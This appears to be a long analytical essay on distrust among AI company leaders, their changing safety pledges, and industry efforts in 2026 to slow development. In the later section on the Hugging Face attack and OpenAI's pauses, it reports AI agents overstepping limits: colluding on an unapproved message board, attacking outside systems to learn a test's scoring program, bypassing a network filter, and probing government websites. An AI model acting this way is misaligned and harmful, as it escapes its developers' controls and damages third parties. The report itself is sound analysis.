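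Fortune (2025), drawing on reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, describes two senior colleagues' doubts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, told staff in 2023 that she did not feel comfortable about Altman leading them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, said that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button". Both have since founded their own AI companies, but they raised these doubts while still at OpenAI, when they had no competing business to promote.

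In the spring of 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by the journalist Ronan Farrow that drew on private notes Amodei had kept for several years. According to Tom's Guide's summary of the investigation, *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’*, the notes record concerns about leadership, trust and decision-making, and broadly match internal material attributed to Sutskever. Two sets of records are better evidence than one, but Amodei and Sutskever were senior colleagues at the same company and may have influenced each other's opinions, and neither set proves wrongdoing.

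Days after the article appeared, someone attacked Altman's home. On the podcast *Core Memory* in April, he said that "doomerism talk" had not helped, and added, "I think the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI doesn't help." His complaint was about the effect of the criticism, not its accuracy.

Amodei said more in a Bloomberg interview with Emily Chang in June. According to a transcript of the extended version, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that disagreements over safety alone would not have made him leave OpenAI. He said he left because he could not trust people whose values were not what they claimed, and he spoke of "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", though he did not name Altman. His criticism is milder in the shorter programme, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, which omits the quoted words.

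Chang also asked about a summit in India that February, where the other leaders held hands on stage but Amodei and Altman did not. Amodei blamed a disorganised event and a sudden order from the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Murgia writes in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that the two men refused to hold hands and raised their fists instead.

Chang asked how anyone could trust such people to cooperate on existential risk. Amodei rejected the idea that nobody in the industry trusts anybody. He said some developers are trustworthy and need to get together and put the others "in a position where they have to adopt the same standards". He argued that if most of the industry behaves well, the rest will look bad unless they follow. He said he had often seen companies grudgingly do the right thing while pretending to do something different.

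Amodei wants to make racing alone less attractive by making it embarrassing, so that nobody has to trust Altman. The plan could work for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety policy, but embarrassment will not deter a company from a secret training run. OpenAI would also have to accept standards written by people who have publicly questioned its honesty, and it might suspect them of writing the standards to suit themselves.

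### Insults and advertising

Much of what the leaders say about each other in public concerns customers and money. *AI labs wage a reputational knife fight at Davos* (Heath, 2026) describes two such remarks at the World Economic Forum in Switzerland in January 2026, just after OpenAI decided to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Hassabis said that OpenAI might "need to make more revenue". The next day, Amodei said that Anthropic was not being forced to make money from a billion free users by a "death race with some other large player".

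OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, answered both men. He offered to discuss advertising at any time with Google, which he described as the world's biggest online advertising platform, and he called Amodei's remarks "elitist" and "undemocratic". He also said that people trying to move up from the second tier often say provocative things to get attention. Heath thought Lehane's defence was partly spin, since OpenAI was pursuing the same business customers as Anthropic. Heath also admitted that he helped start the quarrel by asking Hassabis about the advertisements.

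The following month, Anthropic ran television advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" on X, saying OpenAI would never run advertisements like the ones they depicted. He also suggested that Anthropic was authoritarian and wanted to control what people do with AI.

Amodei's critics say his warnings are a kind of marketing. When Chang raised this while discussing job losses, Amodei replied that he always discusses possible remedies too, and that the accusation "is itself cheap marketing". Lehane considers it elitist that Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Amodei explained this focus to Chang by saying that consumer products dependent on advertising have to maximise the time people spend on them, whereas businesses can use AI to cure diseases or make energy cheaper.

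Musk has insulted both Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2026 he described Anthropic's AI on X as "misanthropic and evil", and that summer he revived his nickname for OpenAI's chief executive, "Scam Altman". In September, he and Altman still supported Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. But that same month, Murgia reports, OpenAI and Anthropic were at odds over a claimed solution to a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. A New York mathematician and his collaborator at Anthropic had been close to solving it when OpenAI announced that it had done so, using about 10,000 AI agents.

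The leaders' insults are a poor guide to what they will agree to. Musk endorsed a proposal from a company he had called evil, perhaps because he thought it was right or because endorsing it committed him to nothing.

### Aims, honesty, competence and promises

The leaders talk mostly about aims and honesty, two of the four things that one developer can distrust in another. Musk feared what Hassabis would do with advanced AI, Sutskever and Brockman feared what Musk would do with it, and Altman and Lehane object to the limits that Anthropic would put on who uses it and how. The accusations against Altman are mainly about honesty. Musk's lawsuit is the clearest case of an alleged broken promise, and OpenAI's defence is that there was no binding promise.

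Company leaders say much less about one another's competence than about one another's motives. This is surprising, because motives are harder to document than the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Perhaps a company that has had such an incident is reluctant to criticise another company for one.

An inspector could not settle most of these arguments, because inspecting a data centre would not show whether Altman is sincere or whether Musk wants to rule the world. But a competitor who thinks Altman is dishonest could still believe a trusted inspector's report that OpenAI has not started a particular training run.

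### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei's relationship with Hassabis is the best evidence that distrust is not universal. He told Chang that he had known Hassabis for 15 years, they had worked together on several issues, and their companies "swap safety ideas all the time". He said the companies also imitate each other. Anthropic studied how its models work internally, and Google DeepMind took up similar research. Hassabis's team built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Anthropic wanted to work on biology too.

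At a panel in Davos, Amodei said that what Anthropic and Google DeepMind had in common was that researchers led them. On the same panel, Hassabis said that society would adapt better if AI developed more slowly, but that slowing down "would require some coordination", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

Amodei also has a good commercial reason to speak well of Google, which is one of Anthropic's biggest backers and sells it computing power. Heath left Davos with the impression that the industry had decided to gang up on OpenAI, and Amodei and Hassabis's praise for companies run by researchers sounds like a dig at Altman, who was not there. Musk, by contrast, had once seen Hassabis as a potential dictator.

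Exchanging ideas about safety also sets a company back far less than slowing down would. The two men's trust in each other would not be enough for a slowdown while either expects OpenAI, xAI or a Chinese company to keep going.

### How much the words prove

A statement is better evidence of distrust when the speaker had little to gain from it. Altman and Musk wrote their 2015 emails privately, before they had a company to promote, and Sutskever and Brockman sent theirs to the two people they were criticising. These messages are good evidence that the distrust was real and began before the companies had much to sell. Public remarks from 2026 are weaker evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares at valuations above $1 trillion, and each could hope to win investors, customers and staff by looking more responsible than the other.

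A belief that serves a company's interests can also be sincere. Murgia argues that each company thinks it should be entrusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed, and so each expects a worse outcome if it stops. A former Anthropic researcher told her that the motives were hubris, "fear that the next guy will do it even worse", and being caught up in the story that you are one of the good guys. People who think this way will treat new reasons to distrust a competitor as reasons to go faster.

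But a leader who calls a rival dishonest would not necessarily slow down if he trusted that rival. VandeHei describes Amodei as believing that he must get there before the reckless do. To VandeHei, it is unclear whether "the reckless" means China or Altman. In Davos, Amodei himself said that AI companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

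## Whether the companies have kept their safety promises

How a company acts when a promise becomes hard to keep is better evidence of its trustworthiness than what competitors say about it. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each dropped or rewritten some of their most important safety promises. Whether they broke their word depends partly on the conditions attached to those promises, which were often less prominent than the promises themselves.

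### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would settle the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited this clause as one of the ways OpenAI had given itself good incentives.

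OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition, but that does not prove a breach, because OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close to AGI, shares its values and takes safety seriously. To invoke the clause for Anthropic, Altman would have to declare that a company he has called authoritarian deserves OpenAI's help. The clause also assumes that one project is clearly ahead, so it is of little use when several companies are within a few months of each other.

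*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out a new list that omits the clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This suits a close race better than the old clause did, but it is only a forecast, and Altman does not specify what would trigger such cooperation. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. However, the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it. Altman also promised in *Our principles* to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he gave no reason for omitting the clause.

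### OpenAI's structure and safety staff

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI offered a second safeguard, a cap on what shareholders could earn. It wrote that without a cap, it might be tempted to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of profit. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap. OpenAI's lawyers said in court that the company had become more commercial because of the high cost of development. That is the kind of pressure the cap was meant to resist.

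OpenAI also changed its stated mission. Willison (2026) compared the wording year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) connects the removal of the word "safely" with the move to a for-profit structure. The change is weak evidence about conduct, since a company can delete the word and continue its safety work. Altman's 2026 principles still include building safe systems and doing technical alignment research, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend.

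Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, before leaving for Anthropic in mid-2024. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his complaint that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew the team from the inside, though he was joining a competitor.

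### The White House and Seoul commitments

The leading developers also made voluntary commitments jointly. At the White House in July 2023, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased models from theft and to share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

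Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but the framework may contain little. *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, noted that Google DeepMind had a framework but no publicly known concrete policies. The commitment to publish still influenced legislation. Anthropic (2026) notes that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

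The promise to hold back a dangerous model has had no such success. No law enforces it, and each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The promise also made no exception for a company whose competitors went ahead.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most detailed promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to adopt stricter safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon.

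In its policy, Anthropic promised to use temporary measures if it could not put the safeguards in place immediately, and to withdraw the model if those measures failed. It also promised to monitor models still in training. If one became as capable as the model that needed the stricter security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL, or AI Safety Level, is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

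In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Its reason was that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological weapons was low. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes the effort in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in his own name. He says the company had to build the classifiers into its products, deal with customers whose harmless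 requests they blocked, and persuade busy teams with other priorities to help. He doubts that Anthropic would have achieved this without the policy, though he is unsure the result was worth all the effort.

Anthropic kept this promise, but it changed part of the standard in the same month. Under version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by employees with high-level access to a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and that a few employees would hardly affect it. That may be right, but a competitor would still notice that Anthropic could lower a standard just before it had to meet it.

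### What replaced the pause

Anthropic announced its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. The policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the second list. It still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

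| Situation in which Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that it is well ahead | Pause | Delay for as long as it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all close competitors have contained the risk | Pause | Delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| It does not know enough about its competitors | Pause | No promise to delay |
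| A competitor is going ahead without safeguards | Pause, or lower the standard and tell the government | No promise to delay, unless it is well ahead |

The third row shows the biggest change. The old policy required a company to stop even if it was unsure about its rivals, but under the new one an unsure company may continue. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

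In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

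The main reason Anthropic gives is that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that it had hoped a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but it also lacked strong evidence that the risk was high. The second is that one company alone might not be able to put in place the safeguards it expected to need next. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states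 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models of Anthropic, his employer, lacked the dangerous abilities, because the company might have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but nobody outside could tell whether it did. He offers this pressure as a reason to drop the pledge, but it is an equally good reason to keep the pledge and have someone else do the assessment.

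He also denies that Anthropic was the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity. He seems to mean that they don't want to slow down, even if all the companies did so together. If so, Anthropic dropped its pledge mainly because of rivalry, since it expects these companies to race openly rather than break a promise.

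One criticism is that the change came too early. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless developers press on, "has not yet arisen". The old footnote would have covered that situation if it had arisen. Karnofsky answers that if Anthropic had used the footnote in an emergency, other developers would have learned that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Critics could reply that other developers learned the same lesson sooner from the rewrite.

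Another view is that the promise was misleading from the start. Before Anthropic rewrote the policy, the LessWrong post argued that it never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. Karnofsky partly agrees. He says it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't, and that the company is responsible for that impression. He doesn't believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also says that honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow.

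Anthropic's honesty helps competitors predict what it will do, but they can now expect less restraint from it. The 2023 pledge could have been a credible signal of Anthropic's intentions, since a company that intended to race at any risk had more to lose by making it. But Anthropic's board could always amend the policy, so such a company would have had less to lose, and the pledge was weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

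### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused. Murgia reports that the company objected to uses such as autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance.

In retaliation, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration publicly cut ties with the company. Desmarais writes that the administration also ordered federal staff to stop using Claude. Within hours of the break, OpenAI agreed to its own contract with the department. Desmarais dates that agreement to 28 February, and Google later made one too.

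OpenAI says it negotiated its safeguards independently. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's account "mendacious" and its safeguards "safety theater". If OpenAI's contract ruled out the same uses in practice, the government accepted limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding, and OpenAI made no concession. If the contract was weaker, OpenAI won the business by accepting terms Anthropic had refused. Nobody can settle this without seeing the terms and how the department applies them.

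On either account, OpenAI did not break a promise to Anthropic, because the two companies had never agreed on common limits. Goldman notes that OpenAI had already removed its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. An agreement on common limits would have carried legal risk. Felstead lists promises to restrict output among the kinds of cooperation that could raise antitrust concerns.

The dispute shows how little one company's refusal can achieve when the customer has another supplier. The department got a frontier model anyway, while Anthropic lost a customer and the chance to influence the military's use of its main supplier's models. Other developers saw the government punish a company for setting limits and a competitor take its place within a day. An executive considering a similar stand would have reason to expect the same result.

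Refusing the Pentagon was clearly risky for Anthropic, but it may not have been a bad business decision. According to Goldman, the US military was still using Claude in its Iran campaign in early March, in a system that helped to identify and rank targets. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest at OpenAI's contract. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks, although Goldman attributes the growth partly to demand for its coding models.

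### What outsiders cannot see

Broken promises are easier to find in the public record than kept ones. Anyone can compare the old and new versions when Anthropic rewrites its policy, but if the company had quietly postponed a release because a test went badly, only its own staff might know. Felstead notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and that six companies share information about risks through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Very few details of the information sharing are public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the members disclose their worst problems or only trivial ones.

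Judging companies by whether they kept their promises also favours those that promise little. A developer that never offered to pause cannot break its word by going ahead, and it may be more reckless than one that made an ambitious promise and later retreated. A competitor deciding whom to trust should therefore consider what each company does as well as how often it changes its mind. The delays and pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced from August 2026 are stronger evidence of how those companies act.

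### Bad faith or badly designed promises

Some of this record is compatible with bad faith. OpenAI removed the cap it had offered as a reason to trust it, and left out its most unusual promise without explanation. Anthropic gave up its pledge before the situation that would have excused doing so arose. Both companies were growing very fast at the time and would have lost money by holding back.

Anthropic seems more likely to have meant its promise but misjudged what keeping it would involve. It met the ASL-3 standard when it could do so at what it calls "reasonable costs", refused the Pentagon at some risk, and published its reasons for the rewrite. There is too little evidence to judge OpenAI on its charter clause, since the clause's condition may never have applied. Neither conclusion would reassure a competitor much, because a company that sincerely promises too much is as likely to go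 ahead as one that never meant to stop.

If the companies acted in bad faith, better wording would not help, and the next promise would need a penalty for ignoring its conditions and an outsider to decide when they apply. If the companies made promises they could not sustain alone, the next one should depend openly on what competitors do and require only what a company can achieve. Either explanation is a reason not to let a company assess its own models and rewrite its own rules with immediate effect.

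Anthropic's new promise to match its competitors' safety applies only once Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all of them have contained the risk. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could wait for proof that the others were being careful, and all of them could keep racing without breaking a promise. To prevent that, the companies would have to agree on a date for all of them to start and on who would check.

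## The attempt to slow down together in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their work, and the leaders of several American frontier developers said the whole industry should slow down. By early December the companies had jointly accepted outside audits, but no limit on how fast they develop AI.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the first pauses

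OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, published an investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers.

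Amodei stressed that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder incidents had occurred across the industry.

Employees of the frontier companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. The signatories could not commit their employers to anything, but Amodei later adopted their phrase for his own plan.

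The companies' first pauses were unilateral. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Models from both companies had just broken into other organisations' systems, so each company had reason to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

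### Support for a slowdown in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI was playing a growing part in building its own successors, which he said had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, whatever others did. A common limit among companies in democratic countries and an agreement with authoritarian governments would come later.

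Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and said he favoured letting outsiders examine AI systems for safety, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a longer post in which Altman backed shared standards and outside auditors, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, also supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

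President Trump rejected the idea within days. According to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

The promise to admit embedded evaluators was the most concrete one in this exchange, because outsiders can find out whether a company has kept it. General endorsements of a slower pace did not commit anyone to a delay.

### OpenAI's second pause and the White House Accord

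The Press Trust of India reported that one of OpenAI's agents bypassed a network filter during training on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It said OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced that it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

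On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The accord is the clearest joint commitment of the period, but a company can have excellent controls and a diligent auditor while developing AI as fast as it likes. That is why Zuckerberg and Huang, who had not supported a slowdown, could sign it. The accord also has no penalties, so an auditor could embarrass a company but could not fine it. Karpf (2026) makes the point about penalties in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when discussing Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors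 affect banks only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had shared internal data and let METR interview staff. Using an index of benchmark scores, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average, but METR gathered those figures through informal polls and interviews.

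Anthropic had also finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so training continued while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. This was consistent with his plan, since he had said pacing would not halt training. METR measured a year that fell mostly before his September essay, so the acceleration it found is poor evidence of whether Anthropic slowed down afterward.

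METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) made its conclusions public, but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, rivals have to trust METR, because they cannot check Anthropic's speed themselves without learning how to match it.

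The report also raised the question of whether Anthropic was following its own rules. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### Two statements on 30 November

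Amodei's second essay proposed principles for legislation and announced two further steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

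On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that these limits would rise over time and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI also decided to publish a measure of its models' progress that it considered commercially sensitive. The company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

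WPXI quotes Amodei as wanting to block models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which is close to what Altman and Brockman suggested. But Amodei asked Congress for a law, while they proposed shared industry standards.

A few days later, companies that could not agree on a limit to the pace of AI development did act together on encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers could not break, according to *AI #197*, by thezvi. The US government was urging the same thing, and no company had to give a competitor an advantage.

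### What the pauses cost and who could check them

A pause works as a costly signal only if it hurts a company that is racing more than one that sincerely wants to slow down, and if rivals can confirm it. OpenAI's September pause covered its most capable models and probably contributed to the loss of a planned release. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports. Competitors could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not been released, but not whether training had stopped.

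Still, the pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because even a company determined to win the race would have had to stop work on agents that kept escaping its controls, if only to protect itself from lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI was also soon competing again, and by early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi described as the latest frontier model.

Anthropic's delay looks better by this standard because no incident forced it. Amodei wrote that the company had acted "proactively" and called six weeks "very substantial". But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose sales and prestige by starting one training run late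 while the rest of its research continues towards the same capabilities. Six weeks is less than an eighth of the extra year that Amodei hoped for in September.

Lifland thinks the 14-day wait matters more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The wait should hurt a company that is racing more than one that sincerely wants to slow down, because it delays the use of each new model to build the next. But Anthropic exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which projects qualify.

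The same critical blog points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day in January when pretraining begins. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes Anthropic delayed something.

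Anthropic kept releasing models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. On the day of the second essay, the shares rose 15.9%. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, though it also does not suggest that they punished Anthropic for it.

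*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's announcement on LessWrong. One commenter suspected that the pause was an ordinary gap between training stages, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using its computers to refine them. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third expected Amodei to be honest because lying would throw away Anthropic's reputation for a very small gain, but thought this might not hold in the last few months before superintelligence. If that is correct, competitors could rely on his word now, but perhaps not in those last months, which they fear most.

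### Why no joint limit followed

Distrust is one of several explanations for the lack of a common limit, along with profit, competition law, opposition from the White House, fear of China and disagreement about the danger. All of these were present throughout the autumn, so this single case can show what the companies managed to do in spite of them, but not how much each one mattered.

Karpf's explanation is profit. He observes that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers of AI but not concerned enough to delay his company's stock listing, which raised $81 billion. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. That risk gives a company good reason to take few safety measures on its own, but less reason to refuse a joint limit, which would slow its competitors too. Amodei argued that developers would keep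 their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. A joint limit could still hurt companies whose investors had paid for rapid growth.

Competition law probably discouraged the companies from negotiating privately, but it did not stop either company from announcing a pause and inviting others to match it. The government could also have reduced the legal risk. It had six of the most important companies together on 29 September, but chose an accord about auditors and internal controls. The legal obstacle therefore lasted partly because the White House did not want a slowdown.

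President Trump's opposition best explains the lack of a binding limit, because only the government could have imposed one on unwilling companies. It explains less about voluntary restraint. Trump did not prevent Anthropic from delaying its training run, and nothing he said would have stopped OpenAI from adopting the same 14-day wait.

Disagreement about the danger helps explain why Meta and Nvidia would not have joined willingly. It explains the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI less well, since both companies' leaders had endorsed pacing and proposed safety requirements at successive thresholds. They still needed to agree on what pacing meant. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, and that endorsing it is much easier than defending any particular mechanism. Lifland, for example, supports waiting periods but thinks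 that capping the compute used for AI research would work better than Amodei's thresholds. Even companies that trust each other cannot sign an agreement until they choose a mechanism.

Distrust is hardest to separate from rivalry. OpenAI complained that it did not know its rivals' standards, which a company might say because it wanted to slow down but feared being the only one, or because it wanted an excuse to keep going. The order of events offers a partial test, because a developer that only distrust keeps from slowing down should do so once it sees a rival slow down. OpenAI paused in late September, and within about a month Anthropic had decided to delay its next pretraining run. But Anthropic gave safety reasons for the delay, and it released two models in November. OpenAI could read about Anthropic's delay from 26 October, and had released another frontier model by early December. The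 two companies may have been cautiously starting to reciprocate, or each may have been following its own schedule.

Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause suggest that trust alone would not persuade him to support one. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and presumes that he would not. Amodei does want a slower pace, though, and a reliable way to check on OpenAI might change how far he is willing to slow down.

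### Could four executives settle it themselves?

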